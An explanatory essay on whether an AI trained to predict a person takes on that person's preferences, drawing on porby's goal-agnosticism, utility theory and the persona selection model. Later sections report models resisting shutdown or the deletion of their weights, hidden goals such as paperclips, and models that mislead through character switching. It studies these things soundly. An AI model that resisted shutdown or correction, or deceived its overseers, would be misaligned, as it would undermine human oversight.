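# Does an AI trained to predict one person take on that person's preferences about the world?

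## The question and the concepts it needs

Imitation learning trains a system to act as a demonstrator does, using records of the demonstrator's actions. Engineers have applied it to driving since the late 1980s and later to helicopter flight and video games, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) recount in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* When the demonstrator is one person, the trained system gives the probability of each thing that person might do next, and an operator can carry out the predictions as actions. People have preferences about how the world should go. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether predicting a person well enough to stand in for them gives a system such preferences too, and about whose preferences those would be.

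For example, suppose Alice manages client accounts at an office. For several years, software records everything she does at her desk: the messages she receives, the files she opens, the replies she types and the drafts she deletes. Her firm trains a system on these records to predict what she will do next, then connects it to her mail account. From then on, whatever the system predicts Alice would write goes out as an email from her. Alice wants her clients to renew their contracts, and she would rather lose a sale than mislead a customer. If the predictions are good, the emails serve both wishes, even though Alice is no longer at her desk.

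In *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023), the LessWrong writer porby describes the limiting case, a predictor that perfectly predicts what one specific human would do under all conditions. Alice's system falls short of this because her records are finite and cover mostly office work.

### Prediction and imitation

A predictor here is a system trained to give the probability of what comes next. Its context is everything it receives as input before it predicts, which for Alice's system might be an email thread, her calendar and the time of day. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Alice has a policy whether or not she could state it. The predictor has one too, because its probabilities for Alice's next action are also a rule for choosing an action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats the imitator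 and the demonstrator as the same type of object, a policy that picks actions given past interactions with the environment.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The training data pair each situation with the action the demonstrator took in it, and the system learns to predict the action from the situation. Foster and colleagues stress that the learner never sees a reward and that the theory does not assume the demonstrator acts optimally. A clone of Alice therefore learns her typing errors and her habit of putting off invoices along with her skill. Language models fit the same scheme. They predict the next word or piece of a word from the text before it, and the writers of the training text are the demonstrators.

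Training needs a measure of error. The usual one is the logarithmic loss: for a context x in which Alice took action a, the loss is

−log p(a | x),

where p(a | x) is the probability the predictor gave to that action. Suppose a client asks Alice to bring a deadline forward, and the predictor gives 0.7 to "she agrees", 0.2 to "she refuses" and 0.1 to "she asks for time to think". If Alice agreed, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.36. If she refused it is 1.61, and if she asked for time it is 2.30. Training adjusts the predictor to lower the average over all the records. Bluffing does not help. If Alice really agrees to such requests 70% of the time, refuses 20% and stalls 10%, the predictor above has an average loss of 0.80, while one that claims 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an average loss of 0.97. The lowest average belongs to the predictor whose probabilities match Alice's own frequencies.

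The formula contains the context, Alice's action and a probability, with no term for what happened after she pressed "send". The loss on that record is the same whether the client renewed or left. But Alice chose her words with the client's renewal in mind, so her wishes shaped the data that the predictor has to match. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two facts matters more.

### Utility functions and what they describe

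Decision theorists describe preferences precisely with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the agent's choices maximise expected utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses an example about an umbrella, and the same numbers can describe a choice about a contract. Alice has a draft contract and thinks it 60% likely to contain a mistake. She can have a lawyer check it, which makes it correct but a day late (utility 5), or send it now, which results in either a faulty contract (0) or a sound one on time (10). Checking is worth 5 and sending now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she checks. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would be in the same order, but checking would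 be worth 4 and sending now 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she would send it. A utility function therefore has to record how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

Numbers like these may look arbitrary. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that they need not be. Their theorem starts from an agent's preferences among lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities, and requires four conditions, which Abram Demski lists in an entry for the Alignment Forum:

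- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. If Alice would rather keep client X than client Y, she would also rather have an even chance of keeping X than an even chance of keeping Y, other things equal.

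If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected u. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so au + b represents the same preferences as u whenever a is greater than zero. Real people meet the conditions only roughly, so "Alice's utility function" is an idealisation. Some departures from the conditions look sensible, such as having no settled preference between two careers.

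The theorem concerns how an agent can be described and leaves open what is inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers have raised this objection to a common argument for expected utility theory. They argue that being representable by a utility function is different from having one, since the same choices also fit a description on which the agent has odd beliefs and does not maximise expected utility. Any utility function that fits Alice would also fit an imaginary printed table of her replies to every possible email, though nobody would think the table had preferences. So the claim that Alice's system "has preferences" can mean that a utility function describes its behaviour well, or that some process inside the network represents outcomes and selects actions to bring them about. Evidence for the first reading is much easier to find.

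### Preferences about what, and in which contexts

An external world state is a way the world outside the system could be, such as one in which Alice's largest client has renewed. The system's output is the probabilities it gives or the text it writes. A utility function can assign value to either. A function over output has the form U(x, y), where x is the context and y is the output. It might assign a high value to giving the reply "Thursday works" a probability of 0.7 in a certain thread. A function over external world states has the form U(w), where w is the world state. If the same context and output occur in two worlds, and the client renews in only one of them, any function U(x, y) assigns both cases the same value, but a function U(w) can assign a higher value to the world where the client renews.

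The difference affects what else an agent has reason to do. An agent that values renewals has reason to take any step that makes them more likely, including steps nobody asked for. As porby points out, a system that values only the right output for each input already has full control over that output, so it needs nothing else from the world. porby calls a system "goal-agnostic" if it meets two requirements. First, it has no unconditional preferences about external world states and is best described by a utility function that values only the "conditional mapping of input to output". Second, a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser with preferences about the world that resist correction.

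The word "unconditional" needs a definition. Write w ≻c v when, in context c, the system behaves so as to favour external world state w over external world state v. Then:

- The system has an unconditional preference for w over v if w ≻c v for every context c.
- The preference is conditional if w ≻c v holds only in those contexts that call for it, for example those that name a certain character.

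Suppose the firm had trained one predictor on threads from both Alice and Ben, who sells for a rival and wants the same client to move to his company. The predictor's replies would favour renewal when the thread was signed by Alice and the move when it was signed by Ben, so its preference for renewal would depend on the name. In a more extreme example, porby joins a machine that does nothing to one that seeks the worst possible outcomes, with a switch that selects which of them runs. The combined machine has no preference about the world that holds in both switch positions, yet in the wrong position it is as dangerous as the harmful machine alone. That is why the definition adds the requirement about random samples.

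A preference can be unconditional and still be outweighed by a stronger one. Someone who mildly dislikes bread (−1), likes cheese (100) and loves garlic (1,000) will choose garlic bread, worth 999, over cheese. In that exchange with a commenter, porby notes that the dislike of bread still subtracts its one point. For the definition, then, w and v should differ only in the feature at issue.

A change in the facts can also look like a change in preference. In March, Alice urges a client to renew. In April, after the product develops a fault, she advises the same client to leave. She may have had the same ranking throughout, preferring renewal of a working product to no renewal, and no renewal to renewal of a faulty one. The decision theorist Leonard Savage handled such cases by describing outcomes more fully. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "I bring a bathing suit to the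 beach" counts as an outcome, but "I have a bathing suit" does not, because its value depends on where the outing goes.

This remedy is easy to overuse. If the position of porby's switch counts as part of the world state, even the combined machine has one fixed ranking, which favours nothing when the switch is on one side and catastrophe when it is on the other. Conversely, porby concedes that any agent, including Alice, can be described with a utility function so conditional that it never mentions the outside world. The definition therefore depends on the phrase "best described", which a footnote explains in terms of simplicity. On this reading, a system has unconditional preferences about the world when attributing them to it gives one of the simplest accurate accounts of its behaviour, though deciding how simple an account must be is a matter of judgement.

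"Every context" is ambiguous too. It could mean every context in Alice's records, or every context in which the system might ever be used. A preference that shows up in each of a hundred thousand office emails may disappear or change in a message about a flood.

### The training process, the predictor and the deployed system

The question could be about any of three things in Alice's office. The training process compares predictions with Alice's records and adjusts the network's numerical weights to lower the loss. The trained predictor is the result, a function from contexts to probabilities that does nothing until someone supplies a context. The deployed system, the only one of the three that sends email, consists of the predictor, a program that picks a reply from its probabilities, the mail account that sends the reply, and the loop that feeds the client's answer back in as new context.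 Its success depends on what happens when it acts, as well as on a low loss on old records. Cohen and colleagues write that when an imitator runs in the demonstrator's place, we probably want events to unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting throughout.

An answer about one of these need not hold for another. porby, pressed by the same commenter, advises drawing a box around the specific agent under discussion. One can describe the training process as an optimiser with a preference about the model it is shaping, which is external to it. The model can still lack unconditional preferences, and a character it portrays when prompted may have plenty. Similarly, a thermostat by itself favours no temperature, but the same thermostat set to 72 degrees does. Whether Alice's system is more like the thermostat alone or the thermostat with its setting depends partly on whether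 the box includes her name at the top of every context.

A simulated character is the person or figure whose behaviour a predictor is currently producing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic similarly distinguish "the Assistant", the character whose replies a language model predicts, from "AI assistants", the whole systems that companies deploy, in *The Persona Selection Model*. In the office example, the simulated character is Alice as the predictor portrays her, who may differ from the real Alice.

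### Two ranges and three answers

Training data can be broad in the situations it covers or in the people it covers, and those who call it "broad" often don't say which they mean. Data that shows Alice at work, in a quarrel, with a windfall, and under threat determines more of her preferences than data from work alone. Adding people leaves the same or fewer preferences in common, because each new person can remove preferences from the shared set but never add to it. Data from ten years of Alice's life would cover many situations but only one person, while a single tax form completed by a million taxpayers would cover many people in only one situation.

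porby holds that the answer depends on this coverage. On this view, a predictor trained on a wide variety of agents and tasks is goal-agnostic, meaning it has no unconditional preferences about the world, but one that perfectly predicts a single human in all conditions is not, because humans are not goal-agnostic.

Others assign the preferences to the person the system predicts. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to a character in text that a model generates, but potentially fraught to attribute them to the model itself. The wish to keep the client would then belong to Alice, or to the simulated Alice, much as a character's ambitions belong to the character rather than to the novelist. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model might also have some agency of its own, apart from the character's.

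The remaining view is that training a system to imitate can produce goals that no person has. A subagent, meaning a goal-pursuing process inside the trained network, might steer the predictions towards ends that Alice never had. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) collect six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would endanger humanity, and reject all six. Most of these arguments involve some version of this view. Cohen and Hutter start from the claim that a system that seized control of humanity and then let it die out would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human".

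## The view that the answer depends on how much the predictor covers

On porby's view, a predictor's only preferences about the world are those shared by everything it learned to predict. A perfect predictor of Alice alone would have her preferences, but one that also learned to predict several million other people, chess engines and weather instruments would have almost none. It could still write Alice's emails when her name appeared at the top of a thread.

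### What goal-agnosticism requires

porby's definition combines a preference requirement, that the system has no unconditional preferences about external world states, with a rarity requirement, that a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser.

A single preference that holds in every context breaks the preference requirement. The rarity requirement is a matter of degree, and porby sets a very high bar. A footnote in the *FAQ* compares "negligible" to the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that reveals practically nothing about the original. porby compares a large language model to a switch with 10^500 positions, only one of which selects the machine that seeks the worst possible outcomes. Another footnote classifies some sample behaviours. A story about someone deciding what to have for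 lunch is harmless. An actual simulated person deciding what to have for lunch would raise ethical problems but would not be a runaway optimiser, while a simulated genius scientist bent on destroying the world would count as one.

Both requirements concern the system's default behavior. They don't limit what a user can deliberately get from it, and porby considers misuse of such systems an extreme danger.

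### One person, one game and everything else

porby's reason for denying that a perfect predictor of one human is goal-agnostic is short. The predictor does whatever that human would do, so any utility function that describes the human also describes the predictor, and running it has the consequences one would expect from the human. If Alice would rather lose a sale than mislead a customer in every situation she could meet, the same is true of her perfect predictor. The argument makes no claim about what happens inside the network.

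Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, call an agent goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, and they look for the source of that preference in the training objective. On their account, a classifier trained with the logarithmic loss has no goal, but one whose designers give double weight to one class does have a preference. They also hold that a language model is not goal-directed as a predictive model of its training text, even though it often acts like an agent when it writes, because it imitates people, who are agents. By that standard, the number of people in the training data should make no difference, and even a perfect predictor of Alice would lack goals until someone connected it to her mail account or trained it further. porby instead judges the system by the function it ends up computing, so the two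 accounts agree about a model of the whole internet but disagree about a model of Alice.

In one example, a goal-agnostic predictor is prompted to play strong chess, and a new predictor is trained on the resulting moves. Whether the new predictor is also goal-agnostic depends on how its training data treat inputs unrelated to chess. If the data pair those inputs with the original model's ordinary outputs, or with a blank, the new predictor has learned part of the old one's function, much as if someone had added a fixed prompt to the old one. Porby would still call it goal-agnostic. If the data place no constraint on how it responds to those inputs, there are "far more degrees of freedom available for unconditional preferences". Even then, porby does not expect a machine obsessed with chess, because the system imitates play rather than maximising wins.

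The perfect predictor of Alice has preferences about the world because its training has no gaps and Alice has such preferences everywhere. The chess predictor's training has enormous gaps, and nothing in it determines what fills them. Alice's actual office system, which has records only of her at her desk, is closer to the chess predictor. Recording Alice at home and on holiday would close some of the gaps and bring the system nearer to having her preferences, but recording other people would take it further away.

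porby describes that second kind of growth as a sequence. It starts with a predictor of one chess-playing agent, whose outputs fit the agent's own utility function. Then the training data gain a Go player, then players of all games at every level of skill, then everything else people have written, and finally arbitrary computer programs, logs of physical experiments and videos. For each agent i, let S_i be the set of pairs (w, v) such that the agent prefers world state w to world state v in every context. A predictor that reproduces each agent faithfully can have an unconditional preference for w over v only if the pair belongs to S_1, S_2 and so on up to S_n. porby thinks that even a tiny sample of all possible programs would almost certainly empty this shared set.

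A broad predictor becomes narrow in use if Alice's name heads every context, because it then predicts only Alice. porby accepts that narrowing a strong predictor to one kind of output is equivalent to training it on that output alone, but argues in the *FAQ* that the underlying breadth still matters because two systems can produce the same result on one task and differ elsewhere. A broad predictor prompted to play chess at superhuman strength will beat a human opponent, and so will an unlimited search for the actions that minimise the chance of losing. But the search would also interfere with anything outside the game that might lead to a loss. Similarly, when a message arrives about a flood, a broad predictor under Alice's name can draw on other people's behaviour, while a system trained only on her office records cannot.

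### How training would remove a leaked preference

porby also gives a reason to expect that training would produce a successful predictor like the one described so far. The example is a predictor of two agents, one that plays chess and one that plays antichess, a variant in which a player wins by losing all their pieces.

Suppose that half the training positions come from each game, and that each position offers a choice between keeping the queen and giving it away. The chess agent keeps the queen 98% of the time, and the antichess agent gives it away 98% of the time. A network that cannot yet tell the games apart does best by giving each choice a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. Once it uses the rules to tell them apart, it can give a probability of 0.98 to each agent's usual choice, and the average loss falls to 0.10.

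Suppose some of the antichess agent's taste for sacrifice carries over to chess, so that the predictor gives a sacrifice a probability of 0.20 when the true frequency is 0.02. The average loss on chess positions rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the network's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. The slope of the average loss with respect to the log-odds of a sacrifice, log(p/(1 − p)), is the predicted probability minus the true frequency, here 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. Training therefore pushes the probability down, and the push shrinks to zero only when the probability reaches 0.02. In antichess positions the same taste for sacrifice improves the predictions, so training strengthens it there. The result is a conditional preference, which appears in antichess but not in chess.

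The mechanism depends on a cue in the context. If a record shows only the board, without the rules or the earlier moves, the best prediction is an even mixture of the two agents. porby expects stronger predictors with broader data to pick up more cues, including subtler ones, so fewer preferences would stay mixed.

Gradient descent pushes a predictor to make a preference conditional on which agent it is predicting only where the agents differ. If both agents take care to move before their clocks run out, a predictor that favours moving in time in every context makes no errors by doing so, and training doesn't push it to make that preference conditional.

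The training loss cannot correct a model's behaviour in contexts that never occur in training. porby expects behaviour far from the training data to become noise, perhaps with scattered "islands" that resemble different agents and have no reason to share a goal. The exception would be a hidden subagent that controlled the predictions everywhere, but porby thinks predictive training is very unlikely to produce one.

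porby's essay *One path to coherence* adds an argument from simplicity. Consider an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function over A, B and C fits these choices, because they violate transitivity. The agent can resolve this by making its preferences conditional, so that it values answering "A" when the options are A and B, "B" when they are B and C, and "C" when they are C and A. It behaves as before, but now has a coherent utility function over outputs given inputs. porby argues that a predictor that starts out slightly incoherent will tend to resolve the problem this way, provided that the training process favours simple changes, because most of its preferences are already conditional. Turning some of them into preferences about the world would create new conflicts with the rest. Humans differ because so many of their preferences concern the world and depend on one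 another. Making one of Alice's preferences conditional would change others too, probably in a way that she would not endorse. If this is right, a faithful model of Alice alone has no comparable tendency to move away from preferences about the world.

The same essay notes that pressure from outside training could have the opposite effect. When agents compete for resources, the ones that care about keeping resources will tend to control more of the environment, regardless of what the loss function rewards.

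These arguments all concern idealised cases. porby wrote in the *FAQ* that they could not prove the less certain parts of the argument, and gave about a 90% chance that events would turn out closer to porby's expectations than to the imagined questioner's. An earlier essay, *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, describes the subject as a niche with very little empirical data.

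### Sacrificing one prediction to improve the next

A broad predictor might still have one goal that all of its training supports, which is to predict well. A system with that goal would have a reason to make the world more predictable, for example by steering conversations towards dull topics. porby distinguishes such a system from one that predicts well without having that goal, and proposes testing whether a system makes some predictions worse to improve later ones.

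A language model could do this only by distorting an earlier output. Suppose Alice's system predicts both her messages and her clients' answers. At one point in a thread, Alice confirms a date 60% of the time and asks an open question 40% of the time. Answers to a confirmation are easy to predict (average loss 0.2), and answers to an open question are hard (1.5). An accurate forecast of 60% and 40% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that overstates the confirmation at 90% has an average loss of 0.98. Overstating it doesn't reduce the loss on the client's answer, because the rest of each thread is already recorded. That loss averages 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.72 in either case. The total therefore rises from 1.39 to 1.70, and training pushes the forecast back towards 60%.

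porby contrasts this with reinforcement learning that rewards the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, where early steering can pay. The same numbers show how. Imagine that the system's own messages went out during training, and that its loss on the answers they drew also counted. A 90% forecast would then lead to a confirmation 90% of the time, the later loss would fall to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.33, and the total would be 1.31, which is better than the honest 1.39.

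Predictive training gives dense feedback, meaning that every output has its own correct answer and the error is known at once. In one of porby's examples of sparse feedback, a simulated two-legged body earns 100 points if it gets past a distant mark and nothing otherwise. Walking earns the points, but so does exploiting a bug in the simulator that launches the body sideways at Mach 7. A sparse reward leaves room for many strategies that earn it only later, and porby thinks predictive loss leaves very little room for them.

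In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a formal argument based on the same absence of feedback from later events. They show that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of randomly initialised networks that are dangerous at any given level of loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for what happens after its predictions go out. They prove the bound, but give only plausibility arguments that R and C are small. They count the dangerous systems that training might have produced, whereas porby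 counts the dangerous behaviours within one broad system.

### How quickly shared preferences disappear

porby says that the unconditional preferences shared by "a trillion wildly distinct agents" are effectively none. A simple calculation shows what this takes for granted. Let n agents each rank two world states, w and v, independently and at random. The chance that all of them favour w is (1/2)^n, and the chance that all favour v is the same, so they agree with probability 2 × (1/2)^n = 2^(1−n). For ten agents that is 1/512, or about 0.002.

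There are many pairs of states to compare. Out of a million pairs ranked in this way, ten agents would still agree on about 1,950 on average. Each extra agent halves that number, so 21 agents would agree on just under one pair on average.

People's rankings are far from random, though. Suppose each agent has a 99% chance of preferring survival to death, still independently of the others. The chance that all agents prefer survival is about 0.37 for 100 agents (0.99^100) and about 0.00004 for 1,000. Yet an agent drawn at random from either group has a 99% chance of preferring survival.

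The agents' rankings may also not be independent. If all n agents take their ranking from a common source, such as biology, for 30% of pairs of states, and rank the other 70% independently at random, the chance that they all agree on a randomly chosen pair is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2^(1−n). This never falls below 0.3, however many agents there are.

| Number of agents | All agree, ranking at random | All prefer survival, 99% each | All agree, common source for 30% of pairs |
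|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.301 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10^−30 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 × 10^−301 | 0.00004 | 0.30 |

A preference that almost all people share, such as wanting to live, can therefore pass both requirements and still shape most of what the system does. If even one person in a thousand lacks the preference, it is not unconditional, but the system still shows it in nearly every context. It also passes porby's rarity requirement, which excludes only dangerously capable optimisers, because wanting to live does not make someone one of those.

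### Drives that most people share

porby anticipates part of this problem. A footnote considers a predictor trained on all humans, with some preferences left in the shared set, and concedes that it would not be strictly goal-agnostic. porby is "pretty fine with" that result, since goals that literally every human endorses, in properly moderated form, are probably acceptable ones.

A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is more worried about what people have in common. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that an AI trained on human text should be expected to absorb the full range of human goals, especially self-preservation and the pursuit of power. These are instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal a person might have, so they are a likely common source of the kind that keeps agreement from falling to zero. The team's later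 paper on honest predictors claims more cautiously that pretraining on what humans have produced "plausibly leads to imitating human drives". It therefore proposes relabeling human text as a record of what someone said, so that the predictor has to explain people's goals but has no reason to adopt them.

Alice's drive to survive favours world states in which Alice lives, and Ben's favours states in which Ben lives. Ben may not care much about Alice. A predictor that reproduces both drives has no unconditional preference for either person's survival, so strictly speaking self-preservation supports porby's view. But in both cases the speaker favours their own survival. That pattern is harmless while the speaker is a person in an email thread, but less so if the speaker is described as an AI system that someone is about to switch off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises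 this case, observing that many human characters in the AI's position might want to preserve themselves and might deceive people to do it.

An experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) fits this reading. It compared five base models with versions fine-tuned on descriptions of what the model is, such as its weights or a single running instance. The descriptions contained no preferences, intentions or actions. Versions that identified with their weights rejected an operation that would end those weights 45 percentage points more often than the base models did. For versions that identified with the running instance, the increase was 52 points. When the operation threatened something the version did not identify with, resistance fell in 14 of 20 comparisons. The preference therefore depended on what the models had learned to identify as themselves, which makes it conditional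 in porby's sense and also easy to redirect towards the system itself.

The experiment doesn't show where the pattern comes from. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) attributes it to human writing. Longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, which the paper interprets as an echo of how people plead and justify themselves when their survival is in question. This is weak evidence, because it measures wording and would look the same under other explanations. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports a different explanation, from researchers at Palisade, a group that has tested whether AI models resist shutdown. They think the behaviour could come partly from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a system that keeps going earns more reward. Most widely used models have been trained both on human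 writing and with reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour how much of the drive prediction alone would produce.

porby could reply that training data include much besides people. Experiment logs and most programs have no drive to survive, and adding them empties the shared set even if every human agrees. This answers the charge about unanimity. But operators who want someone to answer emails will supply contexts that call for a person, and in those contexts the logs count for little. If the "random sample of behaviour" comes from actual use rather than from the training data, the 99% default returns.

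Another reply is that human drives are moderate. Alice wants to live, but she also stops at red lights and would not rob a hospital for medicine. A faithful predictor of Alice would reproduce her restraint along with her drive to live. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* answers that a system with human goals may have powers no human has, such as acting at great speed and scale over the internet. People's restraint developed without such powers, and few records show how people would behave with them. This is again the problem of unobserved situations, which covering more people does not solve.

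### Rewriting conditional preferences as unconditional ones

The remaining objection is to the definition itself, and it generalises the point about counting the position of porby's switch as part of the world state. For the predictor of Alice and Ben, suppose a state includes the signature on the thread, and that (Alice, renewal) and (Ben, move) each have utility 10, while (Alice, move) and (Ben, renewal) each have utility 0. The predictor's behaviour fits this one fixed ranking in every context. The same method works for any preferences that vary with a context c. If the functions U_c(w) describe those preferences, one can define a single function V(w, c) = U_c(w) and call the result unconditional.

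The trick is legitimate. It is Savage's remedy of describing outcomes more fully, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many consider this the more economical way to make ambiguous preferences precise. porby also grants, in a comment under *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, that an agent that is part of the world can treat its own behaviour as part of the world state. So there is no sharp line between utility over outputs and utility over the world.

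porby's defence is the phrase "best described", with simplicity as the standard. Someone who models Alice with a single ranking of outcomes, plus her beliefs, can account for thousands of emails at once, and a list of what she writes in each context would be far longer. For a predictor of a million unrelated agents, the fixed ranking needs a separate entry for each agent, so it is no shorter than the conditional description it replaces. In between, simplicity settles little. The table for Alice and Ben has four entries, and nothing in the *FAQ* says how many would be too many.

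How simple a description is also depends on the vocabulary used. "Brings about whatever the current character wants" is short, mentions the outside world, and seems to cover every person in the training data. If it were accurate, a predictor of all humanity would have a single unconditional preference after all.

The predictor's behaviour rules this description out. In an exchange with a commenter, porby says that a system that wants something is observably different from one that doesn't, because it takes steps to get it. An agent that valued fulfilling its characters' wishes would have a reason to turn demanding characters into easily satisfied ones. It would also correct their mistakes, because these get in the way of what they want. An accurate predictor does neither. It reproduces Alice's typing errors and her habit of putting off invoices, even when they lose her a client.

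The same test applies to the table for Alice and Ben. Changing the 10 for (Ben, move) to 3 leaves the predictor's choices within each thread the same, since a move is still the better outcome under Ben's signature. But an agent that maximised the new table would prefer threads signed by Alice, where it can reach 10, and would have a reason to route clients to her account. Such a table can always be written, but it describes the predictor correctly only if its author sets the numbers so that no signature is worth more than another, which removes any reason to influence which context comes next. With a million agents, that would take a million such adjustments.

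## The view that the preferences belong to the predicted person

An accurate predictor has no reason to prefer threads signed by Alice to threads signed by Ben, yet the emails it writes under Alice's name are aimed at keeping the client. One answer is that the wish to keep the client is Alice's, and that the predictor relates to her roughly as the laws of physics relate to a person. The laws govern everything a chess player does, and the player wants to win, but we don't conclude that the laws want the player to win, since they govern the opponent too.

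Writers who hold this view often call the predictor a simulator, and others describe what it does as role play. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several predecessors, including the pseudonymous writer janus and a team led by Murray Shanahan. Their own version, the persona selection model, concerns AI assistants. In this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict a large body of text, and post-training, which turns the model into a product, then selects and refines one of those characters, the Assistant.

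### Why the predictor might be distinct from every character

Marks and colleagues give an example from a model that had only been pre-trained. In a short story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce this text, the model has to represent what both characters want. If representing a wish were the same as having it, the model would want both Linda and David to get the job. A simpler explanation is that it wants neither outcome.

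A good predictor of crime novels will have the thief forget the security camera and go to prison when the story calls for it, whereas a system that shared the thief's goal would have the thief remember the camera. When a scene ends, its characters disappear and the model writes the next one. The model never chooses its own context during pre-training, so it is never rewarded for keeping a character in the story.

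The term "role play" may suggest that there is a player behind the role who cares about performing well. The existence of such a player would be an additional hypothesis, as would the existence of a predictor that wants to predict well. The physics comparison avoids this suggestion because it doesn't involve a performer.

### Rival pictures of where the agency sits

Marks and colleagues ask whether someone who fully understood the Assistant's personality, beliefs and goals would ever be surprised by what the AI assistant did. They arrange the possible answers between two extremes.

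One view is the "masked shoggoth", named after a popular drawing of a tentacled monster holding up a friendly mask. It holds that the model itself has goals, perhaps ones no human would recognise, and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. In Alice's office, the emails would read like hers until writing something else served the model's goals better.

At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the characters as programs. On this view, only the characters pursue goals. Post-training might add simple devices, such as a content filter, but no new agent. Someone who knew Alice thoroughly could then predict the emails, except for the model's own mistakes.

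Between these extremes, the model might develop a simple mechanism for choosing which character to portray, which Marks and colleagues call a router. If developers reward an assistant for keeping users engaged, it could learn to try out characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters cares about attention. In an appendix, Marks and colleagues consider a model that can portray one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train this model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to portray the first character lying, or to switch to the second character whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system misleads people even though none of its characters has lied.

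The model could also predict the Assistant through another human-like figure, such as an actor playing the part. A faithful actor would portray the Assistant accurately and make no difference to the result, but an unfaithful one might use the role for its own ends, like an actor playing Hamlet who stops mid-scene to demand higher pay for actors. Familiar plots could also distort the prediction. A model that has learned from many stories about trusted employees who turn to embezzlement might continue a long thread by having Alice embezzle, though the real Alice has never considered it.

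### The evidence for each picture

There is good evidence that the Assistant is built largely out of human and fictional characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers wrote the start of a private thought for Claude Opus 4 about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, which is a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal.

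Studies of the networks' internal activity also support this view. Researchers can isolate patterns of activity, called features, that correspond to concepts or traits, and most of these features survive post-training. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Another group found a direction in the activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be biased, because features inherited from human text may be easier to interpret than new ones.

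None of this rules out another agent behind the character. Text written outside the Assistant's voice is better evidence on that question. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. A plain predictor would do the same, so this is evidence against a strong shoggoth, meaning a hidden agent that pursues a goal everywhere.

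A coin-flip experiment complicates this view. In the text given to the model, a user proposed two tasks, one for heads and one for tails, and the text broke off just before the user announced the result. In one version, heads meant calculating a dice probability, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant writing a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water, which it strongly dislikes. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with the tasks varied and the sides swapped, it assigned substantially higher probabilities to the outcome it preferred. Before post-training, the same model usually stayed near 50%. An accurate predictor should also have stayed near 50%, because the user was the one reporting the flip. Post-training had therefore made the Assistant's preferences affect the model's predictions of what the user would say.

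On the shoggoth picture, this happens because the model itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system picture, the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters, and on the plot-based picture, the model has learned to expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues conclude that observations like these provide little evidence for one picture over the others. The observations do refute the strictest version of the operating-system picture, on which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor.

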